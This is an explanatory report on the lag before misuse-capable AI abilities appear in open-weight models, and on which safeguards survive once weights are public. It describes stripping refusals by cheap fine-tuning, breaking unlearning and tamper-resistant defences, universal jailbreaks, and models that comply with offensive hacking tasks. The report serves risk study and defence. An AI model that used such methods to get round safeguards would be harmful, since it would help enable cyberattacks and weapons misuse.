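# Open-weight release lag: when misuse-enabling AI capabilities become freely available

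## Why might the date of open release matter more than the date of first arrival?

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through a service such as a chat application. For several years the most capable models have been closed, and open-weight models have matched them some months later. People who work on AI safety care about this delay, the release lag, because models are acquiring some abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as writing working software exploits or guiding a novice towards a dangerous pathogen. A developer can police the use of such an ability while the model stays on its own servers, but most of that policing becomes impossible once an open-weight model has the same ability.

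Weights are the numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs improve, so they store whatever the model has learned. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the resulting weights are a file that is cheap to copy. Anyone who has the file can run the model without asking the developer. They can also continue training it on new data (fine-tuning), which changes its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost.

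For misuse, the release stage that matters is the one at which a model's weights become downloadable. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of release, from models that no outsider can access, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights and finally weights published with training data and code. People often call everything from downloadable weights upwards "open source", but most such models come without their data or training code, and some carry restrictive licences. These licences do not necessarily prevent prohibited uses. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the models allegedly turned up in Chinese military work anyway.

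Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it has four ways to control misuse. It can monitor use by logging what users ask and running classifiers, smaller models that flag dangerous requests or answers. It can ban users who break the rules. When someone finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its trained refusals, the developer can fix the problem for every user at once. It can also withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the cyberattack skills of frontier models (the most capable of their time) since 2023, judges that publishing the weights permanently ends all four controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

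*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) observes that a developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model but can't make users install it, and that people who want the flaw have reason to keep the old copy. Websites that distribute models can delete dangerous versions, which stops many casual users, and developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with companies that run open-weight models for paying customers (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). Neither measure affects copies on private machines.

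### The argument in five steps

The case for watching the open date more closely than the closed one goes like this:

1. A misuse-enabling capability, meaning an ability that would materially help someone cause serious harm, first appears in a closed model.
2. While only closed models have it, their developers' safeguards block or deter much of the misuse.
3. Some months later an open-weight model matches the capability.
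4. Anyone who holds that model's weights can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.
5. So wide, uncontrolled access to the capability begins at open arrival.

The date of open release could matter more even if closed models are not safe, but only if the danger rises sharply on that date. Each step in this argument needs its own evidence.

Only running the same tests on closed and open models can establish that closed models get there first. On AISI's cyberattack tests, the most capable models have consistently been closed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a reason to expect this: new abilities tend to appear in the models trained with the most computing power, which few companies can afford. But there is no lag if a rich developer publishes its best weights, and some dangerous abilities may not need a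 rich developer. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a predictor of protein structures trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the same year. They think similar tools could matter a great deal for bioweapons. A university group could build one and put it online the same week.

It is harder to establish whether safeguards on closed models block much misuse, because developers hold the best records (refused requests and closed accounts) and are most likely to have missed the misuse that succeeded. The public evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' own security analyses, which report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. They also report that people who try to bypass safeguards still succeed at a high rate. Leaks can also defeat safeguards. Meta offered its first Llama model to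 researchers on request, and a week later the weights were on the internet (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*).

The matching step needs a measured lag, and the measurement depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers spend drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompts, larger budgets or further training. If testers put too little effort into the open-weight models, the lag looks longer than it is. In mid-2026 AISI estimated the lag in cyberattack skills at 4 to 7 months, and thought its set-up had probably underrated the open-weight models slightly.

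Researchers test whether safeguards can be removed by trying to strip them out and then checking that the dangerous ability remains. Small teams have repeatedly removed trained refusals at low cost. The conclusion that the open release date matters more also needs evidence about people. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lack of expertise or the price of computing can still keep someone from using a downloaded model. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory skill and materials. If these obstacles are large, misuse may begin long after people gain uncontrolled access.

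### Two intervals and an example

Put three dates on a line. On one of them a closed model first shows the misuse-enabling capability (its closed arrival). Later an open-weight model matches it (its open arrival). And somewhere on the same line, before both or after both, a closed model first shows a research-useful capability, one that lets AI do a substantial share of valuable research work. Two subtractions give the quantities that matter:

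*release lag = open arrival − closed arrival, for the same capability*

*research lead = open arrival of the misuse-enabling capability − closed arrival of the research-useful capability*

Open arrival is closed arrival plus the lag, so the research lead also equals:

*closed arrival of the misuse-enabling capability + release lag − closed arrival of the research-useful capability*

This example uses invented numbers, with months counted from an arbitrary start. A closed model can build working exploits in month 10 and an open-weight model can do so in month 18, so the lag is 8 months. If closed models became useful for research in month 6, the research lead is 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 months, during which AI can work on defences before the exploit-building ability is public. If they become useful for research in month 14, after a closed model can already build exploits, the lead is still 4 months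 because the open-weight model arrives 8 months after the closed one. If they become useful in month 22, the lead is −4 months, and attackers have the public model before defenders have much AI research help. The table repeats the calculation with a lag of 3 months.

| Closed models become useful for research in | Research lead if the lag is 8 months | Research lead if the lag is 3 months |
|---|---|---|
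| month 6 | 12 months | 7 months |
| month 14 | 4 months | −1 month |
| month 22 | −4 months | −9 months |

The lead grows by one month for each month of lag and for each month by which research ability comes earlier. The dates are hard to pin down because abilities arrive gradually, so each date depends on where someone sets the threshold. An error of two or three months in each could easily turn a lead of 4 months negative. "Closed arrival" can also mean either the day a developer first has the ability in-house or the day it releases the model, and defenders outside the company can usually do nothing with the months in between. Published lags, including AISI's, tend to count from release dates because outsiders can observe them.

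A positive lead doesn't guarantee protection either. In this example, a defence that researchers finish in month 17 and hospitals install in month 25 arrives too late despite the 12-month lead.

This report compares misuse with research, rather than with, say, economic growth, because research offers the most hope. If AI can do useful safety and defensive research early, the world might use the interval before open release to fix weaknesses. Joe Carlsmith expresses a version of this hope in *AI for AI safety*, which describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, AI systems that people can safely use help make the next ones safe and the world harder to attack, through better cybersecurity, cheap diagnostics, disease surveillance and faster vaccine development. He wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop, and he thinks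 the best chance may lie in a "sweet spot" where AI is already a great help with safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. He is unsure that such a period will exist, or last long.

Carlsmith mainly worries about AI systems acting against people, while the research lead concerns people misusing AI systems. The research lead follows the structure of his argument but uses an earlier deadline, the day a dangerous ability becomes public. His capability loop also reveals a weakness in the formula, which treats the arrival dates as independent. AI that speeds up AI research may also bring forward the dangerous ability, and the lead would then shrink as the work goes on.

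### Where the idea came from

GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, is the standard early example of delaying a release for safety. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the nine months let OpenAI study risks on the smaller versions and gave others time to "adapt and react".

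OpenAI used the time before releasing the full GPT-2 model to study how it might be misused. Four outside research groups agreed to study questions such as how readily readers believe the model's text and how extremists might use it, while OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion of misuse, hardly any attempts, and little technical skill among the people discussing it. It admitted that it could not say the same of state-backed groups, whose activity is much harder to see. Meanwhile, students at Brown University had built and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. GPT-2's release lag was therefore nine months if one counts OpenAI's own release of the full model, and arguably less if one counts the students' copy. A developer can choose when to release its own weights but not when others release theirs, and sometimes its own weights leak.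 In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

OpenAI had called its plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw and wait a while before publishing it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison held. They argued that publishing helps both attackers and defenders, and that which side gains more depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and could apply it, and on whether a fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. Publishing software flaws tends to favour defenders, since a patch often takes weeks to write and then installs automatically over the internet. The AI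 misuse they had in mind mostly exploits social habits. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication does less for security in AI than in software.

Shevlane and Dafoe also found that a publication most benefits people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have the skill to apply it but could not have discovered the same thing alone. When the publication is a set of weights, that zone includes people who could use a model but could never afford to train one. The open release date is the one that matters to them, though it may make little difference to a state with its own AI programme.

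Their reasoning implies that a month of lag should help more against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. They expected defenders to do well in software security, whereas some viruses have no vaccine, and faster warning does not change that. This is odd because finding and exploiting software flaws is now one of the AI abilities people worry about most.

By 2023 the dispute had moved to foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable models would soon be too risky to open-source, "at least initially", and proposed gradual release and supervised access for researchers and auditors instead. They thought such models might become safe to publish later, once society was more resilient and safety methods had improved, so the question was already one of timing.

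Kapoor and colleagues argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools such as web search already allow. They examined seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left out parts of the analysis needed to show any added risk. They judged the marginal risk low for automated hunting of software flaws and already considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Their judgement on software flaws explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyberattack ability that AISI had seen since its testing began, so the 2024 judgement is probably a poor guide to what happens when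 open-weight models reach that level. Bengio and colleagues add that if people judge each release only against what is already available, every step can look acceptable while the total risk grows large.

A separate line of work explains why anyone should expect open-weight developers to catch up. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), described what happens when AI needs less data, and Pilz and colleagues carried the idea over to money. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on computing. The performance *p* of the resulting model is

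*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

where *f_h* turns dollars into computation and *f_a* turns computation into performance. Hardware and algorithms both improve, so both functions rise over time. If *p* stays fixed, the necessary spending falls and more people can afford it (the access effect). If *i* stays fixed, performance rises (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A dangerous ability should therefore start with the biggest spenders and spread to everyone else, while the biggest spenders move on to something stronger that they might use for defence. Pilz and colleagues describe the time between the discovery of such an ability and its spread to malicious actors as a critical period, and warn that publishing weights ends it at once. They also doubt that stronger models always help. Even a very good protein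 predictor may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

Bernardi and colleagues describe what society could do in the period before open release. They trace harm through a chain of steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Limits on models act on development and diffusion, and become less effective as more people become able to build models. Adaptation acts on the later steps. For example, a company can defend against AI-written phishing emails by hiding its staff's contact details, training staff to spot fakes, and keeping false documents on its servers so that a successful thief learns less.

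The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), gave the interval between first arrival and open release its best-known name, the "adaptation buffer". She separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Since a fixed level gets cheaper to reach every year, permanent restriction would have to become increasingly invasive while working less and less well. She prefers a modest delay that defenders use intensively to prepare. One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay open release. Another is to forecast a dangerous ability sooner, so that preparation starts before even a closed model has it, though the release lag does not include those extra months. She does not promise that this will be enough, because AI might advance too fast, or someone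 might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking.

There are good reasons to doubt that the open release date deserves this much weight. People already misuse closed models, so the months before open release are less controlled than the argument assumes. Open weights also help defenders, who can study, adapt and privately run them. Commey (2026) adds in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that well-funded attackers may steal a model, train their own on its outputs (distillation) or buy access through intermediaries sooner than volunteer software maintainers can find a substitute. In that case, withholding the weights delays defenders more than it delays these attackers, though it may still delay attackers more overall because opportunistic ones lack such routes.

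## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public?

The case for watching the open date assumes that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. How easily they can do so depends on where the safeguard sits. Monitoring runs on the developer's computers, so it is absent as soon as someone runs the model elsewhere. Trained refusals are part of the weights and are released with them, but an attacker can remove them with a little work. If the developer kept a dangerous subject out of the training data, the weights contain little knowledge of it, and an attacker would have to add that knowledge, which might take more resources than many attackers have.

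| Safeguard | What it depends on | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, request classifiers, account bans, withdrawal | The developer's control of access | Run the model elsewhere, where none of these apply |
| Trained refusals | Habits in the weights | Undo them with a little further training |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Weights altered to make an ability hard to recover | Usually recover it with more, or different, further training |
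| Filtered training data | Knowledge the model never had | Supply it, through long further training or through documents |

### Safeguards that need a gatekeeper

Monitoring, bans and classifiers act only on requests that pass through the developer's service, so they don't apply to copies of the model that people run themselves after release. Labels on AI-made content also become optional. A company that runs an image generator can add an invisible watermark to every picture, but someone who runs the same model at home can leave that step out.

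A developer can publish a filter for others to use alongside an open-weight model. The French company Mistral did so with Shieldstral, a small classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital that runs an open-weight chatbot has good reason to use such a filter, but a criminal doesn't. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that anyone with the weights can trivially bypass these filters, but still recommend them because they prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give other companies something to build on. The framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights.

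Several proposals would restore some control over open-weight models. Websites that host models could check who downloads them, though people often re-upload modified versions without the original restrictions. Developers could hide a fingerprint in the weights so investigators can trace a modified copy to its source, but a determined person can remove it. Researchers are also working on encryption that would let a model run only after someone authorises it, but nobody has yet shown that this works at the scale of a frontier model.

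A model's size may currently limit misuse more than any of these safeguards. The Beijing company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page. At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to use such a model will have to rent it from a company that runs it, and that company can monitor customers and refuse service much as the original developer could. But customers choose which company to use, and a well-funded group can rent the hardware and run the model itself.

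Even some opponents of restrictions think access controls drive attackers away. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that the strongest hacking abilities should be widely available in closed models and that American companies should publish more weights. But he also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams would watch and block them. He thinks an attacker can make an open-weight model more useful than a closed one by removing its safety training and training it further in hacking.

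### Refusals travel with the weights but come off cheaply

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests paired with suitable refusals, or by rewarding it when it declines. This training mostly changes when the model answers, and the chemistry or programming knowledge it would need remains in the weights. Removing the refusals therefore takes very little data, because the model already has the knowledge.

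In their 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, so they used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Özcan and colleagues add that users may not notice, because standard tests often fail to detect the change.

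Removing refusals exposes more dangerous ability in a large model than in a small one. Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski, Dillon Bowen and colleagues built *The Safety Gap Toolkit* in 2025 to measure the difference between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them. They tested two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on hacking and on knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry. The difference grew with size, as expected, since a small model has little dangerous ability for refusals to suppress. A developer who looks only at refusal rates could therefore think a large model is as safe to publish as a small one.

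This evidence is limited because most of it comes from models much smaller than today's largest. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the biggest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so they expect most of the risk at the frontier to come from well-resourced actors. But once one professional team removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, everyone else can download it.

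Some open-weight models refuse so rarely that an attacker who uses them for hacking has few refusals to remove. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that when the British and American governments' AI testing bodies tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

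### Can training make a safeguard stick?

If refusals are too shallow, a developer might try to remove the dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. The usual approach is to train the model further until it does badly on questions about the dangerous subject but still does well on everything else. Unlearning looks good on tests, but Tse and colleagues conclude from the research that it tends to obscure the knowledge without erasing it. In one case they cite, fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject defeated a leading method. A model that learns well from its prompt can also pick the knowledge up again when a user supplies it.

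Tamper-resistant training is a more ambitious approach that tries to make a model resist later changes. *Self-Destructing Models*, a 2023 paper by Peter Henderson, Eric Mitchell and colleagues, gave an early demonstration. They trained a small language model to be a poor starting point for guessing a person's gender from a biography, while keeping it good at guessing the person's profession. Attempts to fine-tune it to guess gender then made little progress.

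Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and colleagues applied a similar idea to dangerous knowledge in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2024 paper. Their method rehearses the attack during training:

1. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model to recover the blocked ability.
2. The method measures how far the attacker got.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less next time, and a separate training goal protects the model's ordinary abilities.
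4. It repeats this with many different simulated attacks.

Some safeguards have reportedly held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Earlier methods often failed within a few steps.

These results did not hold up well when Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues retested several such defences under varied attacks in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, also from 2024. Small changes to the set-up, sometimes just a different random seed, could break a defence that had looked durable. An attacker with a private copy can try as many variations as their resources allow and needs only one to work, whereas the defender can test only against attacks that somebody has thought of. Tse and colleagues treat the problem as open and say that current safeguards typically fail against at least some of the changes an attacker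 could make.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The most durable protection so far is to screen dangerous material out of the training text before the model learns from it. Language models learn most of what they know during pretraining, when they process an enormous body of text.

The main experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published in August 2025. They tested whether removing documents about biological threats from a model's training data would make it harder to teach the model that material later. A list of suspicious terms flagged documents, and a small classifier decided which of those to drop. This filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filter, and compared them on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological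 threats. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions and did just as well on unrelated tests.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on as much as 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of text about biological threats. The models trained on filtered data resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose protection was added after training, which usually failed within a few dozen steps. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing is quick because the model already has the knowledge, but here the attacker had to teach the subject, which required a large amount of text about it.

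*Deep Ignorance* also found that the filtered models could use the missing information when researchers put it into the prompt, as a search tool would. A technique that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous content helped with this weakness, but fine-tuning easily undid it. No combination of defences tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. The filter would still hamper a novice, who would have to find and recognise the right documents. Doing that for the novice is a good part of the help an expert tutor would give.

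In the same month, Anthropic tried something similar on a wider subject. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Yanda Chen, Mycal Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models on the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect. The effect was modest and the models knew little to begin with, but filtering hardly reduced their other abilities.

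It is hard to know how far these results apply to the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a much stronger model might infer some of the filtered material from ordinary biology. Tse and colleagues note that researchers haven't established which training texts produce which abilities, or how to identify the relevant texts reliably at scale. The tests also measure only knowledge, which is just part of what a weapon-maker needs. Tse and colleagues also describe training a model so that a dangerous ability collects in a separate module that the developer can withhold at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

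### Moonshot's attempt to remove one skill

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to hold back a single ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier whose weights it was about to publish. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more post-training. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. It covered hundreds of subject areas and improved the model in all of them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5.

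Its hacking ability also rose. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open release, the company removed security-related data from both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier interprets the skill as a by-product of broad coding data, but it was not entirely accidental, because the reinforcement learning tasks included security problems.

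Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the security data. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's normal defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and it had to gain the ability to run any code it liked. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for the earlier and rival models as well:

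| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, without the security data | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |

Without filtering, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The remaining 47.7 points came from general coding ability or from security material the filter missed, and the comparison can't separate the two.

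Failures doubled from 9.5% to 19% with the filter, but a rough calculation suggests that it makes little extra work for an attacker. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the unfiltered model would succeed about 54% of the time on a single attempt and the filtered one about 43%. The filtered model would then need between four and five attempts to do as well as the unfiltered one does in three. The extra work could be greater in practice, because real tasks differ in difficulty and some may now be out of the filtered model's reach. A score near the top of a test can also hide a bigger difference that harder tasks would reveal.

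Filtering did much less here than in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because Moonshot started late. It filtered the additional training for K3.1 Pro, but the model inherited everything Kimi K3 had learned, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. The kind of skill being filtered probably matters more. Knowledge of biological threats is largely a body of facts in a fairly small set of documents, and a model can lack it and still be good at biology homework. Writing an exploit takes careful reading of code, debugging and an understanding of how programs use memory, so a developer who filtered out these skills would no longer have a good coding model.

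If that is right, filtering works better against biological misuse than against cyberattack. Delaying release may work better against cyberattack, if Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning about patches holds. A developer worried about both would then have reason to filter biology and delay the release of hacking ability, though one commercial model and a few small research models are weak evidence for a general rule.

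Moonshot's stated aim for K3.1 Pro was to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, not to make the model bad at hacking. By its own figures it succeeded, since the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the unfiltered one would have scored above it. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps people who defend old software that rarely gets a security review. But DeepSeek's score shows how little one developer's restraint can do alone. A hacking skill becomes freely available when the first developer publishes a model that has it, and that will often be a developer who didn't filter.

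Moonshot evaluated K3.1 Pro as released, but an attacker could fine-tune it on security material, which is plentiful in public sources. *Deep Ignorance* offers only weak reassurance about this risk, because its models had to learn a subject nearly from scratch, whereas K3.1 Pro already solves four-fifths of the tasks.

### Assessing the model an attacker would use

Tse and colleagues build their framework around this problem. For a closed model, a developer can reasonably assess the system as customers will meet it, with its instructions, refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, they say, the assessment has to cover the most that a well-resourced person could get out of the weights after modifying them. One can write the quantity like this, where *M* is the published model, *m* is a modification such as fine-tuning, and *C* is the dangerous capability of the result:

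*C\*(b) = the largest C(m(M)) over all modifications m that cost at most b*

In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 10% of the questions on a test of dangerous knowledge. One has the knowledge but refuses to share it, and $100 of work can raise its score to 70%. The other was trained on filtered data, still scores 10% after $100 of work, and reaches 50% only after $1 million. Someone who tested only the released versions would rate them equally safe. The formula leaves out monitoring and bans because they are not part of *M*.

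Ordinary testing, in which evaluators send prompts and read the answers, puts only a lower limit on *C\**. Evaluators get a better estimate by modifying the model as an attacker would, which requires full access to the weights. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test on the company's own open-weight model before its release. Tse and colleagues would base the release decision on the result. They think developers should publish the weights freely only if the risk is acceptable both for the model as released and for modified versions, including those with the refusals stripped out. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, they recommend a restricted or staged release, and they would suspend a release that crosses a red line. They also want a lower danger threshold than for closed models, because no monitoring will catch what the test missed.

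The answer depends heavily on the attacker's budget, *b*, and developers rarely say which attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that they describe the attacker before testing, by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Tse and colleagues use a coarser scale that runs from ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, to groups with resources like a developer's own. Testing only against the strongest of these would be a mistake, because they fall outside Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". The modifications that matter most are those that cost far less than building the model. Because one skilled team can publish its modified copy, the budget of the most capable person willing to share is often a better guide than that of the person who does the harm.

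The release lag depends on when an ability becomes openly available. If that means the first day people could get it from public weights at a modest cost, scores for models as released will sometimes put the date too late. The error should be small for hacking, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 barely refused, and larger for models that refuse or have gaps in their training. The estimate can also go out of date, because attackers keep finding better ways to use the same weights. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

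### How much better are closed models in practice?

The comparison so far assumes an ideal closed model, but the safeguards on real ones can be bypassed too. The Next Web reported that Far.ai, a safety nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that work on many different dangerous requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 20-cent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo was carried out through the closed developer's own service. Judged only by whether a skilled person can get past the refusals on a given day, closed models would often have little advantage.

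Closed models have an advantage because their developers can monitor use and block jailbreaks they find. Someone attacking downloaded weights can search in private, needs to succeed only once, and can keep using the result. A closed developer's safeguards therefore depend largely on how well it monitors use, so a company that keeps its weights private but ignores its logs offers much less protection than the word "closed" suggests.

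Default safeguards on open-weight models also have some value, mostly against people who use a model unmodified. Someone with a passing impulse to do harm may well stop when an ordinary application refuses the request. Such people are probably far more numerous than professional criminals, though individually less dangerous. Refusals do less against anyone who knows where to find copies with the safeguards removed. Even then, a copy of a very large model is of little use without machines to run it on, or a company that will run it without asking questions.

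## How far behind are open-weight models in general ability, and how is that measured?

Most estimates of the release lag are based on general ability, meaning scores on broad collections of tests in coding, mathematics, science and office work. Estimates made in 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months. Release dates are public and hardly anyone disputes them, so the differences come mostly from the choice of tests and how the time is counted.

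The basic calculation has four steps:

1. Put all the models, open-weight and closed, on one scale of ability.
2. Take the day on which an open-weight model's weights became public.
3. Look back for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score.
4. Subtract the earlier date from the later one.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag at release for the major open-weight models since May 2024. He counted the days since a closed model first reached the same level on the Progress Index, a scale published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach that level, 64 days earlier.

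On 3 December, Raschka put the same model 93 days behind, but only because another 29 days had passed (64 + 29 = 93). The 64 days are the release lag, which stays fixed once the weights are out. The 93 days are the age of the best ability that anyone could download on 3 December, which grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

The average lag depends on whether you average over days or over releases. Suppose a new open-weight leader appears every two months, and each is three months behind when its weights come out. The lag then climbs from three months to five before the next release brings it back to three. The average over days is four months, and the average over releases is three. Headlines usually follow releases, when the lag is at its lowest. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that Chinese developers look a day further behind for every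 day without a release and then seem to catch up all at once.

### How an index puts many tests on one scale

No single test can track AI progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that a test can't distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%. Models improve so fast that they don't stay between those scores for long. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one index using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams.

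The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, uses the simplest version. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

If ability equals difficulty, the model has a one-half chance of solving the task. Nobody knows *θ* or *δ* in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the record of which models solved which tasks. The estimate allows for difficulty, so a model that took only hard tests isn't penalized for its low scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them, so a model from 2024 and one from 2026 can be compared on the same scale.

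CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) gave the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 91% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, so the gap narrows to 8 percentage points. The actual scores follow this pattern. On three mathematics competitions, the two models finished within three percentage points of each other. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

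The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adds a second number for each test, describing how sharply scores rise with ability. The Progress Index that Raschka used is also an item response estimate, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is a weighted average of a handful of current tests. The company changes those tests from version to version, so scores from different versions can't be compared.
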